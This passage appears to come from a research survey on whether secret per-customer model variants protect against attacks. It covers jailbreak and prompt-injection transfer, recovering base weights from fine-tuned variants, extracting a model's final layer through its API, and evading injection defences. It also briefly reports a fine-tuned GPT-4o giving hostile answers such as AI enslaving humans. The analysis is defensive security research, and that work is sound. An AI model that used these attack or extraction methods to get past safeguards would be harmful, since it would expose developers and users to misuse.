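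Tracing gives the seller a new secret to protect. In Zhang and colleagues' basic scheme, the seller can throw the seeds away after making the copies, but a seller who wants to trace attacks has to keep a record of what is distinctive about each copy. A thief who stole that record could work out how each customer's copy differs from the original. Tracing also identifies only a copy, which may lead to nothing more than an account in a false name. An attack prepared on the stolen base model presumably wouldn't point to any customer, since it wouldn't depend on the differences in any one copy.

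### Working back to the base model

Some developers give customers the weights of a model, for example to run on their own computers. If the developer makes each customer's variant by fine-tuning one private base model, the customers may be able to reconstruct that base between them. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, did this with variants made by low-rank fine-tuning, the method that adds a small correction to a frozen set of weights. For variant i, each corrected matrix is

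W′ᵢ = W + Mᵢ

Here W is the base matrix, which all the variants share, and Mᵢ is variant i's correction. The attacker has several W′ᵢ but neither W nor any Mᵢ. A plain average of the variants is a poor estimate of W because the corrections don't cancel completely.

Horwitz and colleagues use the fact that each correction has a low rank, meaning that it can change the matrix in only a few independent ways. Their method subtracts the average of the variants from each variant and keeps only the part of the difference that a low-rank correction could have produced. It then removes these estimated corrections from the variants and averages again. The new average is closer to W, which gives better estimates of the corrections, and the method repeats until the result settles. It doesn't need training data or run the model.

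They tested it on three published models. Five variants were enough to recover the base model for an image classifier and for the image generator Stable Diffusion. The Stable Diffusion variants came from a public website where users share them, and were not made for the experiment. On a standard measure of difference between images, where zero means identical, pictures from the recovered model scored 0.009 against those from the true base, while pictures from the plain average scored 0.482.

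In separate tests on Mistral-7B, a language model, the attack used 12 variants made by ordinary fine-tuning and 8 made by preference training, which teaches a model to favour the answers people prefer. The average squared error in the recovered weights was about ten million times smaller than with plain averaging for ordinary fine-tuning, and smaller still for preference training. The recovery took less than five minutes on a group of desktop graphics cards. An attacker doesn't need to know the rank of the corrections, since he can work it out by comparing pairs of variants. The same comparison shows whether a variant came from a different base.

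Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence, and a developer can't recall weights that customers already have. Their recovery method hasn't been shown to work after full fine-tuning, which they expect to be the hardest case. It also requires weights, so it doesn't threaten a company that keeps every copy on its own servers. But if a developer gives customers low-rank variants to stop attacks from spreading, a dozen cooperating customers could recover a base model that nobody had stolen and learn exactly how each of their variants differs from it.

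### Language models

No published study seems to have given each customer of a language model a different variant and measured whether jailbreaks carry over between variants. Zhang and colleagues list text as future work and suggest that tying classes would be easy to adapt to it, because the method changes only a model's output. A language model's classes are the possible next words, but the model often picks a word at random according to the scores instead of always taking the highest. Even if the model was certain of the next word, a tie with α = 0.8 would give that word a score of only 56% and its randomly chosen partner 44%, so the text would soon become nonsense.

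The closest evidence comes from language models that differ only in their training runs. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with three separately trained base models for each of 25 training datasets. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which made 150 models. They drew 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and compared how often each prompt got past each model's refusals.

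Two models with the same base had almost the same weaknesses, with a correlation of 0.984 between their prompt-by-prompt success rates. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the bases were trained separately, and only to 0.779 when the training data also differed. The pattern was the same with a second set of safety data and in smaller models. The cheapest way to make many copies is to repeat the last stage of training with a new random order, but these results suggest that this would protect customers very little.

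Separate base models helped less than the correlations suggest. Chang and colleagues took the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model and measured how well they worked on another. The prompts were 99.4% as effective on a model with the same base and 93.1% as effective on one with a separately trained base, but separately trained image classifiers usually stopped more than nine attacks in ten. The difference is probably that the image attacks look for the smallest change that fools one particular copy, whereas most of these prompts wrap a harmful request in wording that works on many models.

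Differences between variants would matter more to an attacker who had only one prompt. The same one of 91 jailbreak templates worked best on both models in 67% of pairs that shared a base, but in only 27% of pairs with separately trained bases. The attacker might therefore need a few tries to find the template that works best on another customer's model.

These models had at most a billion parameters, and the prompts came from public collections. Strings computed on one copy's weights might transfer less well to other copies. A developer could also make customers' copies differ by more than the order of their training examples. Tan and colleagues' keyed defence comes closest to this, though some attacks prepared with a wrong key still got past it.

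## When the variant itself leaks

In the earlier comparisons, the attacker had the base model or another customer's copy, but not the weights of the variant he was attacking. A thief who steals those weights can prepare his inputs on the same model the service runs, so they no longer have to transfer from a different model. The value of a secret variant therefore depends on how likely a thief is to get the base without the variant, and on what protection remains if he gets both.

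### Where developers keep the two models

The American policy research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government for its report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which considers five environments in which a developer has to protect a model. The last two columns of the table are inferences from how secret variants work and don't come from RAND.

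| Environment | Base model present? | Secret variant present? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Yes | Only if the developer trains each variant from scratch |
| Research, including fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, since the developer makes it there |
| Internal use by the developer's staff | Possibly | Possibly |
| Public service | Not needed | Yes |
| Another organisation's own computers | Not needed | Yes |

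A thief who breaks into the public service gets the variant and doesn't need the base, and one who breaks into the research environment gets both. The defence helps only if the base leaks without the variant, for example from the training systems, from a forgotten copy, or in a theft before the variant existed. It works best when the developer has published the base model and keeps the variant only on its own servers, because an attacker who wants the variant still has to break in.

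RAND lists 38 ways thieves could get a model's weights, including through an additional, less secure copy. It recommends centralising all copies on a few monitored systems with controlled access, and giving fewer people access because the experts it consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. These measures make theft less likely, but they may also put the base model and the variant in the same store under the same administrators, so that anyone who gains access to one can also take the other. A developer who wants the variant to stay secret after the base leaks would have to store the two separately, with different staff and credentials.

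Suppose q is the chance that a thief who has the base also has the variant. If he has both, nearly every input that works on his copy of the variant will work on the service. If he has only the base, his inputs succeed at the transfer rate t. His average success rate is then

q + (1 − q)t

With a transfer rate of 20% and q at 30%, the attacker succeeds 44% of the time. If a much better modification cuts the transfer rate to 1%, he still succeeds 31% of the time. However good the modification is, the secret can't be worth more than log₂(1/q) bits, or 1.7 bits here. RAND scores how feasible each route is for different kinds of attacker, but nobody seems to have published an estimate of q.

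RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. It cites press reports about Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

### A small secret is easier to carry

RAND points out that the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. For systems that must withstand most operations by leading state-backed groups, it recommends hardware that limits how fast data can leave.

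These limits protect a secret variant less well, because the difference between the variant and the base can be tiny, and someone who already has the base needs only that difference to rebuild the variant. The low-rank corrections that Tan and colleagues trained had about 0.06% as many parameters as their 7-billion-parameter model, or roughly 4 million numbers, which take up 8 megabytes at two bytes each. If the developer generated random noise from a seed, the secret is only a few bytes long.

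A small secret is also easier to store securely, and a developer could keep it in the same kind of system that stores encryption keys. But the server has to combine the modification with the base model before it can answer queries, so the complete variant is in the server's memory while the service runs.

The recipe for the variant can leak as well. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's framework to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI systems. They argue that this knowledge is harder to protect than weights because it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and can escape through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Study participants rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. The main remedy they propose is compartmentalisation, so that few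 people know the whole method and few systems hold it. They also note that someone with access to a model's weights can work out some of the methods behind it.

For hidden fine-tuning, a leaked recipe would probably do less damage than leaked weights. Tan and colleagues' attack worked about as well whether or not the attacker had models trained on the target's kind of task. A developer who publishes the method and relies only on a key, as Kerckhoffs recommended, doesn't have to worry about employees leaking the method.

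### What protection is left

Ordinary fine-tuning gives no protection once the weights leak, since Tan and colleagues' fine-tuned models were as easy to attack directly as their base models. Fine-tuning designed to make a model resist attacks might do better, because some of that resistance should remain after a leak.

Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, tested two defences of this kind against injected instructions. StruQ separates the user's request from outside text, such as a web page, and trains the model to follow only instructions in the request. SecAlign trains the model to prefer an answer to the user's request over one that obeys the injected instruction. In the main test, the injected instruction was to print a particular word, and an attack counted as successful if the answer began with that word. Each result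 covers 50 requests.

The comparison attack was GCG, with access to the defended model's weights. The auditor also had versions of the model that the developer saved during defensive training. Yang and colleagues don't expect a real attacker to have these, although a thief who broke into a research environment might find them.

| Defence and model | Standard attack | Standard attack with as much computing as the audit | Audit with intermediate versions |
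|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ, Llama 3 | 26% | 50% | 100% |
| StruQ, Mistral | 88% | 90% | 100% |
| StruQ, Qwen2 | 48% | 52% | 90% |
| SecAlign, Llama 3 | 6% | 12% | 88% |
| SecAlign, Mistral | 18% | 22% | 96% |
| SecAlign, Qwen2 | 32% | 32% | 84% |

Yang and colleagues summarise this as a rise from "near zero" to as much as 100% on StruQ and 96% on SecAlign. "Near zero" fits SecAlign on Llama 3, but StruQ was already weak against the standard attack. The phrase also fits a harder test, in which one planted text had to work on 198 requests that the attacker hadn't used to prepare it. This test is closer to a real attack, because someone who plants text in a web page doesn't know what the user will ask. On SecAlign, the standard attack succeeded on at most 3.5% of these requests, and the audit succeeded on 75% to 90%.

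Another of their experiments matches the case where a base model and its variant are stolen together. The attacker had the base weights and the defended weights but no intermediate versions. He succeeded on 90% of requests to the SecAlign version of Llama 3, and each attack took about an hour of computing on average. The sample was only 20 requests, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%, but even 70% is far above the standard attack's 6% to 12%.

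The base is therefore still useful to a thief who already has the variant. With the defended weights alone, no attack that Yang and colleagues tried on this model succeeded more than 16% of the time. A developer who builds a defended model on a published base has already given attackers one of the two models they need. If the developer also publishes the defended model, as Meta did with a version of Llama 3.1, attackers have both.

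According to Yang and colleagues, later attacks broke the same defences without the auditor's special access. One of the two papers they cite, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, shows that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against both jailbreaks and injected instructions, using methods that include automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers. As the title suggests, the developer has to settle on a defence before the attacker designs an attack against it. Keeping the variant secret denies the attacker what he needs to design that attack, but only while he lacks the weights.

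Wertheizer and colleagues report more encouraging results against attackers who have the defended weights, but there is reason to be careful with those results. SecAlign also looked strong against a standard attack with full access, until a stronger test reversed that finding.

Some protections don't depend on the weights. Yang and colleagues recommend strict limits on which tools an AI agent can use, so that a hijacked model can do little harm. These limits still work even if a thief has every weight the developer owns and knows exactly what the limits are. Yang and colleagues also recommend detectors that examine prompts and answers, but many detectors are themselves models whose weights can leak.

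RAND suggests a secret that is much easier to produce, a privately known prefix that the server adds before each user's prompt. The developer can replace it in seconds, and a thief who copies the weights from storage doesn't necessarily get it. The prefix may not stop a planted text that works across many different prompts.

### Replacing a leaked variant

An owner who loses a cryptographic key can generate a new one, and replaceability was the first test of whether a hidden change counts as a key. Cryptographers also expect each new key to be independent of the old ones, so that an enemy who has captured the old keys learns nothing about the new one. Secret variants often fail this requirement because variants with a common origin tend to share weaknesses.

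Random weight noise passes this test. Suppose a thief steals one noisy copy and prepares an input on it, and the developer then draws new noise. The replacement differs from the stolen copy by both the old noise and the new, so the spread of the effect is √2 times as large as between the base model and a noisy copy. In the earlier example with σ = 0.004, an input with a margin of 0.2 on the base model worked on a noisy copy 69% of the time. An input with the same margin on the leaked copy would work on the replacement 64% of the time. The thief does better with the base model he already has, so the leaked copy is no use to him once the developer replaces it. But noise provided at most one bit of protection even before the leak.

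Fine-tuned variants are less independent of one another. A thief with the base and a retired variant has two relatives of the replacement, and Tan and colleagues' attack works better with more relatives. Their keyed defence may hold up better. Copies made with wrong keys helped the attacker only a little, and a retired variant with an old key would be much like one of those copies. A thief with several retired variants could do better by preparing inputs on all of them together.

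Repeating the same defensive training on a similar model isn't a safe replacement either. Yang and colleagues prepared a planted text on their SecAlign version of Llama 3 and sent it to Meta's defended version of Llama 3.1, which had a different base and an updated form of the training. The text worked 63.9% of the time, without access to the target's weights. Texts prepared on the Mistral and Qwen2 models never worked on Meta's model, so the weakness seems specific to a family of models and not general to the defence.

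Yang and colleagues also tried to repair a defended model by training it further on attacks that the audit had discovered. This cut the audit's success rate on 20 other requests from 100% to 50%, while training on texts from the standard attack cut it only to 85%. They describe the experiment as preliminary, and a 50% success rate would still be useful to an attacker.

### New versions from hidden data

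Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues, in *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, designed a replacement scheme for image classifiers. The developer trains every version from scratch on the same original images plus some hidden data that differs for each version.

To make the hidden data, the developer first trains an ordinary model, which represents images internally as points in a space where similar images lie close together. For the class to be protected, the developer picks one point well away from the real examples. The developer then generates artificial images, alters them until the ordinary model places them near that point, and labels them as members of the class. By default, the artificial images amount to 20% of the class's original training data. A model trained on the combined data learns to associate the class with something irrelevant to the task, which shifts its boundary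 in a particular direction. The developer uses a single point because several could pull the boundary in different directions and cancel out.

Ding and colleagues train a pool of 50 candidate models. Whenever they need a new version, they prepare attacks using all the versions that have already leaked, then deploy the candidate on which those attacks succeed least often.

### Measuring an attacker who has every earlier version

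An ordinary transfer rate measures transfer from one model to another. Ding and colleagues also define a compound transfer rate for an attacker who has the weights of all earlier versions and uses them together to prepare inputs. It is the share of inputs that work on at least one earlier version and also on the new one. They also consider a cautious attacker who sends only inputs that work on every earlier version.

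Their theoretical analysis uses a simple problem with two classes, where each input is a point on a plane and each classifier is a straight line. Let Aⱼ be the region of points that version j wrongly assigns to the protected class, which contains every possible attack on that version. The compound transfer rate to version i is

area of the part of Aᵢ that lies inside the earlier regions ÷ total area that the earlier regions cover

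In the worked example, the first two versions have regions of 61.39 units each that don't overlap, so no attack carries over between them. From the third version on, every new region lies entirely inside the first or the second. When the developer plans for four versions, the third region has an area of about 21.4, or 17% of the first two regions' combined area of 122.8. Planning for more versions means fitting more lines into the same limited range, so the third line must lie closer to the first and more attacks carry over.

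The main text gives upper bounds of 0, 0.17, 0.37 and 0.4 for sequences of two, four, six and eight versions. The appendix gives 0.32 for six versions, 0.37 for eight and 0.4 for ten. Recalculating from the appendix's formula confirms its figures, so the main text's bounds for six and eight versions seem slightly too high. The bound approaches 0.5 as the number of versions grows.

These bounds offer limited reassurance because they cover only an attacker who picks at random from all the attacks that worked before. In this construction, the regions of the odd-numbered versions are nested, as are those of the even-numbered versions. An input from the innermost region of either group works on every version in that group. An attacker who knows the method therefore needs at most two tries, however many versions the developer has prepared.

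### Results on real images

The experiments covered CIFAR-10, photographs of skin lesions in seven classes, and the faces of 1,283 people. The transfer rates are averages of the rates from one version to another in a sequence of eight, and the last column converts them into bits.

| Task | Accuracy of the original model | Average accuracy of 50 versions | Mean transfer between single versions | Value in bits |
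|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.1% | 91.4% | 19% | 2.4 |
| Skin lesions | 88.7% | 90.5% | 13% | 2.9 |
| Faces | 98.9% | 98.6% | 2% | 5.6 |

The versions lost almost no accuracy, and the skin-lesion versions improved, perhaps because the hidden data made up for a small training set. If one version leaks, a developer could replace it with another and stop most of the attacks prepared on the first.

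The protection fell sharply as more versions leaked. When the attacker had all seven earlier CIFAR-10 versions, 75.2% of his inputs worked on the eighth, so keeping it secret provided about 0.4 bits of protection. About 90% of these inputs worked on all seven versions he held. An attacker can evidently learn a good deal about the eighth version from seven stolen ones, whereas he could not do the same with encryption keys.

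Ding and colleagues then added an input filter from earlier research, which tries to block inputs that an attacker prepared on a previous version. The attack success rate against the eighth version fell to 22.5%, or about 2.2 bits. In the earlier research, which picked the hidden data at random, attacks transferred about 90% of the time once several versions had leaked and the filter became less effective. The filter therefore works better with carefully chosen versions than with random ones.

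The 22.5% comes from an attack that an earlier paper designed for a different purpose. Ding and colleagues leave stronger attacks to later research. An adaptive attacker would look for inputs that both fool the model and pass the filter.

### Thefts that nobody notices

The scheme assumes that the developer knows when a version has leaked. Ding and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing to decades of research on intrusion detection and to logs that record who opened which file. They add that attacks on a classifier often cause visible errors later, such as a fraudulent insurance claim, which investigators can trace back to the stolen model.

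RAND, however, reports that most of the advanced groups that break into networks stay there for years before anyone discovers them. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, notes that a skilled intruder can copy the weights and leave without altering the original file, so thieves could misuse them without anyone knowing. Errors are also harder to trace in a chatbot than in an insurance system. If a thief uses the stolen weights to get harmful material for himself, there may be no victim to complain.

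A developer could replace the variant on a schedule instead of waiting for evidence of a theft. With monthly replacement, a thief who copied a version at a random moment would have about 15 days on average to use it, but preparing an attack took about an hour in Yang and colleagues' joint-theft experiment. An intruder who is still inside the network can also copy each replacement as it arrives, whereas Kerckhoffs's advice to change the key assumes that the enemy can't steal the new one the same way.

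A missed theft also makes the choice of the next version less reliable. The developer picks the candidate that best resists attacks prepared on the versions known to have leaked, and the filter checks for traces of those same versions. If a thief has a different version, neither measure accounts for it.

### The price of spare versions

To replace a leaked version at once, the developer must train its successors in advance. Otherwise, while a new one trains, the service must either go offline or keep running a model that an attacker has copied. Training the pool of 50 candidates took Ding and colleagues about 50 times as long as training one ordinary model on CIFAR-10, and 85 to 90 times as long on the other two tasks. They acknowledge that the method requires heavy computation for large models, which kept them from testing it on ImageNet.

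Training each candidate separately would be prohibitively expensive for a leading language model. RAND cites a reported $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, so a pool of 50 would have cost about $3.9 billion. A developer would have to make the candidates by fine-tuning one base model instead. For a 7-billion-parameter model, a run like those in Tan and colleagues' experiments takes about 45 minutes on eight processors, so 50 candidates would take less than two days.

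Nobody seems to have tried choosing among fine-tuned language models in this way. It would help only if the candidates had different weaknesses, and Chang and colleagues' results suggest that reordering the training examples isn't enough to produce them. The developer could instead vary the keys or the defensive training.

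## Whether users can detect or reconstruct a hidden change

Few people can break into a developer's systems and steal a variant, but any customer can send it questions. The 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues require that someone who queries a system should learn nothing about its secret. Taken literally, this rules out every useful variant, because one that answered exactly as the base model does would be vulnerable to the same attacks. The practical question is therefore how much users can learn from the answers. They might learn that the service runs something other than the base model, what kind of change the developer made, or the changed weights themselves, and each is much harder to discover than the one before.

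### Telling that the model has changed

A customer may want to know whether a company really serves the model it advertises. An attacker may want to know whether a service runs the model he has a copy of. Both can use the same tests. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare answers that the auditor generates from known weights with answers from the service. If P(y | x) is the probability that the known model gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) is the same probability for the service, the hypothesis is

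P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt x

The test counts how often two answers to a prompt have the same token (a word or piece of a word) in the same position:

distance = agreement within P + agreement within Q − 2 × agreement between P and Q

Suppose two answers from the known model match in 24% of positions on average, two from the service also match in 24%, and an answer from the known model matches one from the service in 18%. The distance is then 0.24 + 0.24 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.12. For identical models it would be close to zero. The auditor rejects the hypothesis that the models are identical if the distance is larger than chance would normally produce.

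In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, with about ten answers to each. With false alarms limited to 5%, the test typically caught rounded and watermarked models about three times in four (median power 77.4%). It caught fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, which adjusted the weights only 42 times. Training on computer code even changed how the model continued passages from Wikipedia. Tan and colleagues' fine-tuning adjusted the weights about 1,250 times, so the resulting variant should be easier to detect.

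Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that didn't match those from Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. The answers from Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's about as much as those from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The test doesn't identify the cause, which could be rounded weights, different settings or a software error.

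Tests can detect much smaller changes if the service also reports the probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely next tokens, as some do. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" ten times, asked for one token back each time, and compared the average log probabilities. This detected a single step of fine-tuning. It also reliably detected the removal of about 0.1% of the weights, whereas Gao and colleagues' test needed half of them to be removed. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the older test. Low-rank fine-tuning was hard to detect with any of the methods.

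An attacker could use such a monitor to learn when the developer has replaced a variant, then retest his inputs. He would also get many irrelevant alerts, because services change for ordinary reasons. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 live services for more than four months and found, for example, nine likely changes across 14 services at one company.

Cai, Shi and colleagues found text-only tests much less reliable in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). They trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of a rounded copy, and the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Gao and colleagues' test detected rounding in smaller models less than 20% of the time, a much weaker result than its designers had reported. On larger models, it did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the rounded copy. A company could therefore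 cut costs unnoticed by mixing the two models. A developer who hid a defensive variant this way would send four-fifths of requests to the base model, where the attacker's inputs already work.

Honest services can fail these tests too. When Cai and colleagues compared several services with their own copies of the same models, with randomness turned off, the answers to 100 prompts never matched exactly. Newer tests try to allow for such differences. *API-TAIL* (2026) uses only the returned text and allows for settings that providers rarely disclose, such as the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates how much of a service's traffic goes to a substitute. When all the traffic went to a substitute, the estimate was 53% for a different base model but only 4% for the same model at a slightly different temperature. A fine-tuned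 variant would presumably fall in between.

Detection alone does little harm to the defence, because a developer who follows Kerckhoffs's principle can announce the variant anyway.

### Traces of the final layer

Output probabilities can also show what kind of change the developer made. In its last step, a typical language model multiplies a list of numbers h, which represents the text so far, by a large matrix W:

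ℓ = W h

The result ℓ contains one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and h has 4,096 numbers (the model's width). The scores then always lie in a 4,096-dimensional part of a 100,000-dimensional space, and W determines which part. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, call this part the model's image. They found that even versions of one model saved at neighbouring points in its training had different images.

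They suggest reading changes in a service as follows:

| Scores | Image | Likely change |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | None |
| Different | Same | New hidden prompt, or fine-tuning that left W alone |
| Different | Differs by a low-rank correction | Low-rank fine-tuning |
| Different | Different | Full fine-tuning |

An attacker with the base weights already has the output matrix W, so he can check whether W could have produced the service's scores. A complete set of scores for one prompt from a service like GPT-3.5 Turbo would have cost less than a dollar in 2024, by Finlayson and colleagues' price estimates.

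The table is less informative about secret variants than it looks. Random noise on every weight would look like full fine-tuning. The low-rank row applies only if the correction changes W itself, and Finlayson and colleagues left an efficient way of detecting such a change to later work. Tan and colleagues' low-rank corrections changed matrices in the model's earlier layers, so the image would have stayed the same. A developer can deliberately leave W unchanged so that an attacker with the base weights learns nothing new from the image.

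Knowing the kind of change wouldn't help the attacker much, because Tan and colleagues' attack worked about equally well on both kinds of fine-tuning. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) investigates whether an outsider can work out the subject of a low-rank variant's training data, but Tan and colleagues' attack doesn't require that information.

A hidden prompt is more exposed. Chauvin and colleagues note that earlier researchers reconstructed prompts from output probabilities, so the private prefix that RAND suggests would be safer on a service that returns only text.

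### What providers restricted

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, independently discovered the same weakness and told the affected companies before publishing. Their cheapest attacks combined the reported probabilities with logit bias, a setting that lets customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. OpenAI and Google both changed their services in response. Blocking requests that use both features makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Removing logit bias would be more effective, and Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover complete scores without it, but customers also use it for legitimate purposes such as blocking unwanted words.

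Cai and colleagues surveyed 11 providers in March 2025 and found that four returned no probabilities and the rest returned at most 20 per token. Later that year, *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) described OpenAI as the only major commercial provider still offering probabilities, and only for a few models. Chauvin and colleagues found them on 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. These services included every available model from xAI.

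Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) showed in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that a model can be identified from the order in which it ranks tokens, from most to least likely, even when the probabilities are hidden. They took 100 complete rankings from a small model and then gave it one more training step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001. The updated model could not have produced any of the 100 rankings.

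Short token rankings reveal much less than complete ones. In a test on an 8-billion-parameter model and its chat-trained version, researchers needed a ranking of 2,481 tokens to tell the two apart. They also recovered an approximate copy of the final layer from complete rankings, but this is impossible with a short enough list. A list of 20 tokens is therefore of little use for either purpose.

*What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that just 20 scores were enough to predict, better than chance, details of an input that the prompt hadn't asked about. This kind of leak exposes information the model has encoded about one input, not the model's weights.

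### What extraction has recovered

Carlini and colleagues' 2024 attack is the best-documented recovery of weights from a commercial language model through its public interface. They tested it on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission. The table gives the cost of the queries.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
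| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths but asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers recovered the final layer only for the first two models, with a typical error of about 0.0005 per weight. To protect the other models' weights, they estimated the cost of the attack without carrying it out.

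The attack yields W multiplied by an unknown square matrix G, because many combinations of W and h could produce the same scores. A thief with the base weights could probably resolve most of this ambiguity, since the variant's final layer should be close to the one he has. If the developer had added fixed random noise of 0.004 to every weight, as in the earlier example, the noise in the final layer would be about eight times as large as the typical error, and the thief could probably recover much of that noise.

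That would still leave the noise in every other layer. In LLaMA 7B, the final layer is a 32,000 × 4,096 matrix of about 131 million numbers, or 2% of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for recovering more than the final layer, because the layers beneath are non-linear. Earlier researchers had reconstructed whole networks almost exactly from their outputs, but only small ones of a simple type, and those methods don't work on production language models. Horwitz and colleagues recovered an entire base model, but they used the weights of several leaked variants, not outputs.

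### What stays hidden under heavy querying

Nobody seems to have extracted more than one layer of a large language model, even with millions of queries. This is the best evidence that a variant's weights stay hidden, but it is weaker than it would be for a cipher because researchers have studied the problem for only a few years.

The answers may also contain enough information to reconstruct the change. An 8-megabyte low-rank correction like those of Tan and colleagues contains 64 million bits. Carlini and colleagues' most efficient method revealed four scores per query with about 23 bits of precision each, or 92 bits in total. At that rate, roughly 700,000 queries would return as many bits as the correction contains, and their attack on ada used up to 20 million queries. The difficulty is in working out the weights from the scores, and nobody has proved that this must be hard.

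An attacker may not need the weights. He could train a copy to imitate the variant's answers and use the copy to develop his inputs, a method that improved transfer in Angell and colleagues' experiments. Training the copy would be easier for an attacker who already had the base model. Carlini and colleagues leave open whether extracting a layer is more dangerous than this kind of imitation.

There is little direct evidence on how much querying helps an attacker who already has the base weights. Queries helped Tan and colleagues' attacker only modestly on the fine-tuned Llama 2 models, but the attacker already succeeded most of the time without them. The attacker also used the queries to improve inputs, not to imitate those models.

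Their keyed defence matters more because it stopped most of the attacks, so breaking it would remove more protection. The key seems hard to extract because it affects the model's answers only through the fine-tuning that follows. But Rusu and colleagues used a substitute to break a keyed image defence without recovering its key, and nobody seems to have tested whether an imitation of a keyed language model would work as well.

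## What secret variants cost, and what they add to an attack

Changing a model's weights can take little effort, but it gives the developer a new model whose behaviour nobody has checked. Testing it takes work, and customers may find the service slightly worse or less consistent. The developer should accept these drawbacks only if the variant makes attacks hard enough to put some attackers off.

### Side effects of fine-tuning

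Fine-tuning often changes behaviour unrelated to the training data. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that ten harmful training examples could undo much of a commercial chat model's safety training, and that harmless data could also make a model refuse less often. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about a fifth of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions.

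A developer making a secret variant would normally fine-tune on harmless data, but this can still make the model less safe. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) cites a fall in safety of as much as 25% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a popular set of general instructions. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues suspect that most well-meaning developers who fine-tune a model don't realise it has become less safe.

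*DataShield* (2026) compares a model's internal state at the end of each harmful request before and after harmless fine-tuning. It scores how harmful the model represents the request to be and how inclined the model is to comply. Both scores rose after fine-tuning. The model could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but it had become more willing to answer both. A developer who checked only whether a variant recognises harmful requests would therefore miss this change.

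*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning can make a model look safer or less safe than the original, depending on the test questions and on who or what judges the answers. Training for more passes through the data generally helped. Training on tasks with very short answers, such as yes or no, sometimes left the model unable to write coherent longer text, so standard safety questions no longer measured anything useful. The developer may then need a different test for the variant, which makes its results hard to compare with the base model's.

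Fraser and colleagues also found that trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up caused surprising variation in safety scores, which matters for a developer who makes many variants by repeating one procedure with small differences. Test results should carry over between variants that behave alike, such as the models that Chang and colleagues trained on reordered examples, but attacks carry over too. The ideal variants would differ only in how they respond to attacks, as Zhang and colleagues' image classifiers largely did, but nobody seems to have produced such a set of language models.

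### How many tests a variant needs

Suppose a variant gives a harmful answer to a fraction p of the requests in some test. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. A developer who sees no failures in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 trials without a failure, and doing so for each of 200 variants would take 600,000.

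| Bound on the failure rate | Trials per variant | Trials for 200 variants |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 60,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 600,000 |
| 0.1%, with 95% confidence in all 200 at once | 8,300 | 1.66 million |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 6 million |

The third row is included because mistakes accumulate across variants. If all 200 had a failure rate of exactly 0.1%, about ten would still complete 3,000 trials without a failure.

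Good variants will often fail such a strict test. One with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of no failures in 3,000 trials. To pass nine times out of ten, a variant would need a failure rate of about 1 in 28,000. The developer could allow a few failures, but would then need more trials to establish the same bound.

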